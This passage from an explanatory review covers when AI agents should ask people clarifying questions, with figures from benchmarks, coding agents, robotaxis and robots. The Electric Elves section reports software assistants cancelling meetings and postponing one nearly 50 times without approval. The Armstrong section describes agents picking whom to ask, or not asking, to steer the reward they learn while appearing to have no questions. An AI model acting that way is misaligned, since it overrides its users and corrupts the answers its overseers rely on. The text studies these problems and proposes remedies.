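The threshold also mattered a great deal. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced GPT-5.1's recall on the household tasks from 48% to 4%, so a developer who wanted slightly fewer questions could end up with almost none. The numbers the agent writes are useful for separating kinds of uncertainty, but they are not measured probabilities.

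### Training when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained both decisions with separate rewards. Their method, CIGAsk, learns from questions that people have already labelled as ambiguous or clear. The reward for deciding when to ask is:

| | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model answers directly | −0.3 | 0 |

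If the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p, these rewards give it an average of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for answering directly, so asking earns more when p is above one third. That threshold is the same whether a mistake would misstate a figure or delete a customer record, although CIGAsk's other rewards also influence what the model learns.

The reward for how to ask compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

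log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. Training multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, calculates the probabilities. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, it learned to ask about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

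The main test was PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial documents. One question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax allowance, but the table contains figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

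The seven-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. The same base model, given a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, did so on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. When CIGAsk was trained without the reward for when to ask, its rate on ambiguous questions fell to 17%. Without the reward for how to ask, the rate was 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

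Because only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, asking about 26% of the clear ones leads to many unnecessary requests. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would request clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of unfamiliar trivia questions, at rates of 5.6% and 9.4%.

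CIGAsk provides the clearest evidence of learning when to ask, since removing one reward nearly eliminated the behaviour. But it answers questions from documents rather than editing files, so its scores are not comparable with those of Deng and colleagues or Matsnev. It also needs someone to label ambiguous requests in advance, which is hardest for ambiguities that nobody expects.

### Missing facts that nobody removed

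In most of these tests, researchers removed a fact from the request and gave it to a simulated user, who could supply it as soon as the agent asked. Language models played the users in the tests by Pu, Vijayvargiya, Deng, Li and their colleagues, while Matsnev's test revealed the full request. The missing details were also familiar, such as colours, years, file names and error messages. Models have seen many examples of people specifying details like these, so they have some basis for noticing when one is missing.

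A request can omit something important and still seem complete. Someone who tells an agent to "clear the counter" may not think to mention the jar of sourdough starter on it. Pu and colleagues excluded a similar kind of case from their benchmark, LHAW. If someone deletes the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, the result is a clear request for all users. The researchers discarded 18 of 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany because the deletion had created a new task in this way. That is sensible for a benchmark, since even a careful reader couldn't tell that an age range was missing. But real users also leave out conditions in this way, and an agent can then discover the problem only from what it encounters during the work.

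The request looked clear until the agent examined the customer database and found 120 records with matching email addresses. An agent that checks for ambiguity only when it first reads the request would miss this kind of ambiguity.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing when their models should ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns about an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. It recommends that the assistant identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects, for instance by favouring reversible actions. In the database, an agent could follow this advice by marking the 120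 records as possible duplicates instead of deleting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists limited knowledge of the context as one reason AI models may act unsafely. According to an Anthropic post on trustworthy agents, the constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. The company also trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing. It wants Claude to research facts itself and ask about preferences that only the user can settle. Li and Zhang's program makes much the same division between checking the world and asking the user. The post describes getting agents to pursue the goals users want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

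Usage data give some idea of how this works in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%);
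- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- requesting passwords or other access (12%);
- getting approval before an action (11%).

In 48% of its stops, Claude was offering the user a choice or clarifying a request, so a large share of its questions probably concern what the user wants. Real developers were answering, so these data usefully complement the simulated tests. However, Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan for the user to approve, may also affect the figures.

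The data can't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't. However, 32% of human interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and a question might have helped in some of these cases. Others may have corrected ordinary mistakes.

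## What do questions cost, and what happens when answers come late?

The calculations for the jar of sourdough starter subtracted 0.25 for asking. That one number combines several drawbacks that behave quite differently. Any question takes some of the owner's attention, even if the answer is one word. It also delays the task if the robot has nothing else to do while it waits. Waiting can do harm too. If the robot asks whether to turn off the hob under a simmering sauce, the sauce may burn before the owner answers. An owner who gets too many questions may start replying without reading them, which makes later answers less useful.

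### What an interruption takes from a person

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) measured how much attention robots' requests for help took by giving the people supervising them a second task. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. When a robot asked for help, the person steered it for a while. Between requests, the person played a memory game, finding matching pairs among face-down cards. The robots lacked skill rather than knowledge of anyone's preferences, but a preference query would interrupt the game too.

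The researchers define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of requests, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average length of the help. They compared three rules for when a robot should ask. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, both earlier methods, ask when the robot's move would probably differ too much from the person's. ThriftyDAgger asks when the situation is new or the robot is likely to fail.

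| Average per run of 350 steps | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Steps the person spent helping | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Rings threaded | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |

People had about 116 free steps with SafeDAgger and 171 with ThriftyDAgger, so they found roughly 0.15 and 0.19 pairs per free step. The extra free time therefore explains much of the difference in the card game, and less frequent interruption may explain the rest.

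ThriftyDAgger made fewer requests than SafeDAgger, but each lasted about 23 steps, compared with 11 for SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger would impose 1.3 times the burden of ThriftyDAgger if switching took no time, and twice the burden if each switch took 20 steps. An agent whose owner needs a while to get back to work should therefore save up its questions where it can.

### Turning a budget into a threshold

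A query budget is the number or rate of questions that people are able or willing to answer. Myers and colleagues picked a threshold for asking by hand to get the number of questions they wanted. ThriftyDAgger calculates its threshold from the share of steps on which the supervisor allows the robot to ask. If that share is 1%, the program sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for all situations the robot has already encountered.

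The program does this separately for novelty and for risk. Novelty is how much the next moves proposed by an ensemble of control programs differ, and risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task. Because a high score on either triggers a request, a 1% budget can produce requests on up to 2% of steps. In a test with one robot, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. To stop control from switching rapidly back and forth, a person who has taken over keeps control until the risk falls below its past median and the robot's proposed move is close to theirs.

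After training with both scores, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either one. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

The threshold does not account for the stakes, however, and it keeps questions within the budget only while new situations resemble old ones. In a home where 10% of situations score above the old threshold, the robot would ask ten times as often as its owner had agreed to. A hard limit would prevent the extra questions, but once the robot reached it, it could not ask even when it was unsure. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget with people's availability, for instance by lowering it at night.

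### Approving without reading

Coding agents provide the best figures on careless answers, because many ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably routine, and a careful reader would also approve 97% of them if that many were safe.

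Stronger evidence comes from a test in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a post on the website Hyrax that reports Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat through the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

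People seem to take more care over larger questions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. Some of those rejections may only be requests for changes, but they still show that people read the plans. Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

Careless answers can make a question worthless. Suppose the kitchen robot is 90% sure that the jar is rubbish and asks, "May I throw this away?" The owner always agrees if it is rubbish, but notices a treasured jar only with probability c. If the robot discards the jar whenever the owner agrees, its average payoff before the cost of asking is

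0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 20 = 2c − 1.1

With a perfectly attentive owner, the payoff is 0.9, as before. If c is below 55%, the payoff is negative, and the robot should leave the jar even after a "yes". At the 17% that testers managed early in a session, the payoff is −0.76. People may well attend more closely to household questions than to permission prompts, but a robot that assumes perfect answers will ask too often and trust the replies too much.

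### Handing over a decision for a limited time

Many early rules for handing decisions to people assumed that the person would reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe cite one in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011; first published in 2002). Under that rule, from Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), an agent hands over a decision if the expected payoff is higher than if it decides alone. Scerri and his colleagues found that making a single choice between asking and acting caused trouble in their own office.

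Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch. Friday often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The first version learned from examples when to ask, then waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

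Scerri and colleagues write the five-minute rule as H(5)A: the human has control for five minutes, then the agent takes it back. With a time limit T, the expected value of such a plan is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting until t. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's decision if no reply does.

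The right time limit depends on where the person is. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a user who hasn't replied yet is equally likely to do so in each minute, as the researchers assumed, 63% of replies arrive within five minutes at the computer but only 8% on the handheld. If the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 1, then waiting five minutes before letting the agent decide is worth 6.7 when the user is at their desk and 1.7 when they are out, ignoring the harm from waiting.

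A time limit on waiting for an answer doesn't always help. If each minute of waiting does the same harm as the last and a reply stays equally likely, the agent faces the same choice after half an hour as it did at the start, so if it was right to start waiting, it is right to continue. It makes sense for the agent to stop waiting and decide for itself when each minute does more harm than the last, as it does when a roomful of people is waiting.

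Friday could also buy time by postponing the meeting. These are the values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for different plans:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

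The enormous losses come from assuming that harm grows exponentially, so only the ranking of the plans matters. No plan is best in every row. Postponing helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because the extra time makes no difference if the user answers at once or can't be reached.

The final version of Friday planned its sequence of actions, weighing the chance of a reply against the disruption caused by waiting and by each postponement. It ran continuously from June to December 2000 for about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the earlier disasters. For most users, it handled at least half of the postponed meetings without anyone intervening. The evidence is informal, since the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and moved the meeting.

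The kitchen robot can wait for an answer more easily, by leaving the jar until the evening, but a car in the middle of a junction can't put off its decision that way.

### How a driverless taxi asks for help

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, employs people to answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistance agents don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. A car sends a request, an agent gives advice, and the car decides whether to follow it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that the agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car.

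In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo says the typical one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These delays don't include the time a car waits for an agent to become free, which can be far longer.

US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their self-driving cars ask remote agents for help, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

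### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

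Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Signals began failing around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an agent answered. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

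The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for every car in the area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the count includes cars stuck in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, so dark signals did not cause all of these stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

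The share of cars that drove on shows that most didn't need a tow, but Waymo did not disclose how long the cars stood still. The city's transport agency responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. It counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had stopped taking passengers.

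A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Two others obstructed fire crews, one at the substation where the blackout began. Another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. So the surge overwhelmed the people who were supposed to deal with its effects, as well as those answering the cars' requests.

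SFMTA admits that its staff can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also believes its count is far too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, but the city documented at least four.

The cars' requests were for information about the road and permission to proceed. Nobody's preferences were in doubt, since everyone wanted the cars to cross safely in turn. But the reason the requests piled up would apply equally to preference queries.

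### One cause, hundreds of questions

When cars have unrelated problems, their requests are spread out over time. Twenty operators who each take 30 seconds per request can together answer 40 a minute. If independent requests arrive at an average of 30 a minute, more than 40 arrive in only about 3% of minutes, and the operators soon catch up.

A blackout puts every car in the district in the same unfamiliar situation at once, so if one car needs to ask, the others probably do too. If requests rise to 60 a minute and the operators still answer 40, the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute.

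The growth slows because a waiting car sends no further requests. Say there are 600 cars, and each one asks once every ten minutes while it is moving. When 200 have stopped, the other 400 send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can handle. The queue then stays the same length, with a third of the fleet stopped and each request taking five minutes. Most stops in this example would end with the car driving on, much as they did in San Francisco.

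Real queues can be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written within days of the blackout, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents free the cars matters. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also asked what would have happened if the wireless networks had failed along with the power.

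This undermines any budget based on ordinary days. If most of a fleet suddenly exceeded ThriftyDAgger's threshold, there would be far more requests than planned. Staffing for the average day would leave too few people to answer them, and staffing for the worst day means paying people to sit idle on all the others.

But when many requests have the same cause, one answer can cover them all. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. In the example, halving the requests to 30 a minute would prevent a lasting queue without adding operators. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It said that its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

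Preferences are harder to handle this way. A developer running 50 coding agents could settle a question about duplicate customers for all of them with one reply if the agents pooled their questions. But if 50 households each have a jar of starter, one owner's answer doesn't settle what the other 49 want.

Reducing demand also works if the company does it early. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and makes fewer cars available when necessary.

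### What the city wanted, and what has changed since

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that its rule-making needed to address. SFMTA disagreed. It asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleets, and to consult local agencies on the plans and test them together. It also wanted data on the number, duration and location of stops, which Waymo treats as confidential. Without this data, the city can't tell how long cars stood near fire stations or on transit routes.

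At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had introduced a system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity, although it had published the numbers of both operators and cars two weeks earlier.

The fleet has grown by about half since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that recalls in November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would now serve 64 cars, but Waymo has not published a newer count of agents.

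The latest regulatory action concerns the cars' driving, not how they get help. California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. One of the recalls also covers junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, which can happen in an outage (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). In these cases the cars went ahead when they should have held back, the opposite of the fault in the blackout. A company that cuts requests for help to shorten its queue has to avoid causing more of these errors.

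Waymo now appears to act sooner. When storms flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, it said it had reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, though at least two cars still got stuck. Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote operators' locations and qualifications, connection delay, and company reporting. A limit on connection delay would not have helped in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for a person to become free.

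## What if the answer is wrong, or the agent can influence it?

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way also stopped and sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

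The car asked before doing anything dangerous and waited for the reply, so the trigger worked and the failure came afterward. The question was about a fact, since nobody disputes that a car should wait for a bus that is loading children. But people can also give wrong answers about their preferences. For instance, the owner of the sourdough starter might think the robot means a different jar.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could deny either. The Office of Senator Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the typical delay to Waymo's US centres is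 a fraction of a second and the stop arms were still out when the car set off.

Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB is also investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off too early, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).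 Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The recall concerns software, so wrong answers from remote agents may have played no part in most of these incidents.

### What errors do to the value of asking

Suppose the kitchen robot is 90% sure that the jar is rubbish, and it mishears its owner one time in ten, whichever answer she gives. There is an 81% chance that the jar is rubbish and the robot hears "rubbish", and a 1% chance that the jar is treasured and the robot still hears "rubbish". If it discards the jar whenever it hears that word, its average payoff is

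0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.61

Leaving the jar without asking earns 0, so the EVOI is 0.61, down from 0.90 with perfect hearing. About two-thirds of the drop comes from the 1% of cases in which the robot throws away a treasured starter.

At a cost of 0.25 the question is still worth asking. But the robot can do worse than its cautious default of leaving the jar if it treats every reply as certain. These are its average payoffs before the cost of asking:

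| Starting probability of "rubbish" | Mishearing rate | Robot treats replies as certain | Robot allows for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | −0.55 | 0 |

In the last row, hearing "rubbish" raises the probability from 50% to 90%, which is still below the 95.2% at which discarding the jar becomes worthwhile. A robot that allows for errors would leave the jar whatever it heard, so it doesn't ask. The trusting robot asks because it expects to gain 0.50, more than the 0.25 deduction for asking, but it ends up with −0.80 on average after that deduction. It was right to leave the jar while it was unsure, but after hearing "rubbish" it discards the jar even though too much doubt remains.

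In the Boltzmann model that Myers and colleagues use for people's replies, mistakes become rare when a lot is at stake. With β = 1, the chance that an owner calls a treasured jar rubbish is about two in a billion. That is reasonable if mistakes come from weighing two similar options, but far too optimistic if the owner mishears, looks at the wrong object or answers without reading, because those mistakes don't disappear when the stakes rise. For example, the remote agent in Austin gave a wrong answer even though the question was about a bus full of children.

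A designer therefore needs to measure the error rate, which requires finding out later which answers were wrong. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. In a kitchen, an owner may not discover that the starter is gone until she wants to bake.

### Checking an answer

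One check is to ask again. Take the robot that starts at 50% and mishears one reply in ten, and have it discard the jar only after hearing "rubbish" twice. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.5 × 0.9² = 40.5% when the jar is rubbish and 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.5% when it is treasured. The average payoff is

0.405 × 1 − 0.005 × 20 = 0.305

The robot needs the second question only if it hears "rubbish" the first time, which happens half the time. If it asks in the evening, when the penalty is 0.05 per question, it gains 0.23 on average. With a penalty of 0.25 per question, it would lose 0.07 on average. A myopic agent would not ask the first question, because that question is worthless without the second.

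Asking the same question again won't catch a mistake that the person makes both times. If an owner has the wrong jar in mind, she will say "rubbish" twice. The agent is more likely to discover the mistake if it shows her a photograph or asks a housemate.

The agent can also compare the answer with what it can see. If remote advice doesn't match the scene, a Waymo car can ask for more clarification or stay put, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

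It is not known why this kind of check didn't stop the car in Austin, but it could fail in two ways. A check that looks only for collisions would let the car go, because the car could pass the bus without hitting anything. A check that rejects an answer only when the car is confident of the opposite would rarely reject one, because the car asks when it isn't confident.

It is better to combine the answer with the car's own evidence than to let either overrule the other. Suppose the cameras give a 90% probability that the signals are active, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

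(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

The answer greatly lowers the car's estimate, but a one-in-three chance that children are crossing the road is still far too high to drive past a school bus. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, one "No" is enough only if the probability based on the cameras was already below about 2%, and at that level the car would have little need to ask.

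Preference queries are harder to check this way because the agent often has little evidence of its own about what someone wants. But it may have some. For example, if the robot saw the owner feed the starter yesterday, it should suspect a misunderstanding when it gets the reply "rubbish".

Confirming every answer would double the number of interruptions, so an agent should ask for confirmation only when a mistake would be serious. If a robot is 90% sure that a jar is rubbish and the user then says "rubbish", there is still a 1.2% chance that the jar is treasured. The expected loss from discarding it is 0.012 × 20 = 0.24, so even a perfectly reliable confirmation is not quite worth the 0.25 penalty for interrupting again. If the jar were an heirloom whose loss counted as 200, confirmation would be worth 0.99, because without it the robot would have to leave the jar.

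Whether an answer needs confirming also depends on what the answer is. If the robot hears "treasured", it leaves the jar and can reconsider tomorrow, but if it hears "rubbish", it does something it can't undo. In Austin, a mistaken "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer. A company could require a second agent's agreement only for the answer that lets the car go.

### Choosing whom to ask

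The errors discussed so far were accidents, and the agent had no incentive to cause them. But an agent that can choose whom to ask, or whether to ask, may also be able to choose the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while already trying to score well on it. Such an agent has a reason to seek answers that make a high score easier to get.

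Their example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and adopts whichever goal a parent names. Banking is easier to achieve, so it earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother to get the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer and has chosen its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

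If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But a child who already wanted to be a banker would score higher by not asking her (10 instead of 9), and so would one who already wanted to be a doctor (1 instead of 0). The child therefore gives up a point under every goal it might end up with, just to get the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it learns on average. They call it influenceable if the learned reward function depends at all on the agent's actions, rather than only on facts about the world. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes can't be rigged.

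They illustrate the difference with chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance it will want white to win, so it can't rig the average. It will reverse the rule anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

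Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a grid of 12 squares. The agents could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half.

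| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the correct goal | Agent with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely from each parent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

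In the first row, the standard agent asks a question even though it already knows the answer, because only hearing the answer makes banking its goal. In the second row, which is more worrying, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps a half-share in the higher-reward goal. To an observer, it would look like an agent with no questions. In these tiny worlds, the agents could learn each parent's answer by repetition, so the results show that the incentive exists, but not how often a practical assistant would act on it.

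### Removing the incentive

The incentive to steer the answer disappears if the answer can only inform the agent about something its actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. It satisfies

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

where R is a reward function, the history is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible worlds. The agent's actions can help it work out which world it is in, but the world alone determines what it should want. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents always agree, since asking either one then reveals the same fact.

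The kitchen robot meets it too, provided that it has an accurate picture of how people answer. With one reply in ten misheard, it hears "rubbish" 82% of the time and becomes 98.8% sure, and otherwise it drops to 50%. The average is

0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50% = 90%

which is where it started, so it can't expect a question to push its belief in a direction it would like. A robot that treats replies as certain goes to 100% or 0%, for an average of 82%. Merely deciding to ask changes what it expects to believe, which makes its learning riggable.

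Suppose Ann calls everything rubbish and her housemate Ben calls everything treasured. A robot that takes either housemate's word as final will ask Ann, because her answer lets it earn a point for discarding the jar. A robot that knows their habits learns nothing from either answer, so it has no reason to prefer asking Ann. It would also have to know how its wording affects people's answers. "May I throw out this spoiled food?" probably leads to permission more often than "What is in this jar?", and a robot that ignored the difference could still steer its owner towards letting it discard the jar.

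For processes that don't meet the condition, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would have written. In the grid, the agent with the fixed goal used this method, with walking straight to the mother as the fixed behaviour.

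The drawback is that designers must choose the fixed behaviour in advance and define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The agent must also estimate an answer that people may never actually give. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for deployment-time queries, since owners change their minds and designers discover that they gave the wrong person the final say. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to correct.

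## What should an agent do when nobody can answer?

If the owner of the sourdough starter is on a long flight when the kitchen robot finds the jar, the robot can't ask them. Its fallback so far has been to clear everything else and leave the jar, for a payoff of 0. That choice was easy because leaving the jar was harmless. A robot that encounters lava may not know which of its options are harmless, so it needs a rule for choosing while its reward hypotheses still conflict.

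### Why averaging ignores ambiguity

The obvious rule is to maximise expected reward, averaged over the posterior. But when reward is a weighted sum of features, as in inverse reward design, the average simplifies to

E[wᵀφ(ξ)] = E[w]ᵀφ(ξ)

The robot therefore acts as if the average reward function were certainly correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this ignores the uncertainty that took so much work to calculate. On the Lavaland map described earlier, the direct route scores 1.4 plus the weight of lava, and the detour scores 0.8. If that weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, its average is 0, so the robot drives through the lava, as it would if it knew lava was harmless.

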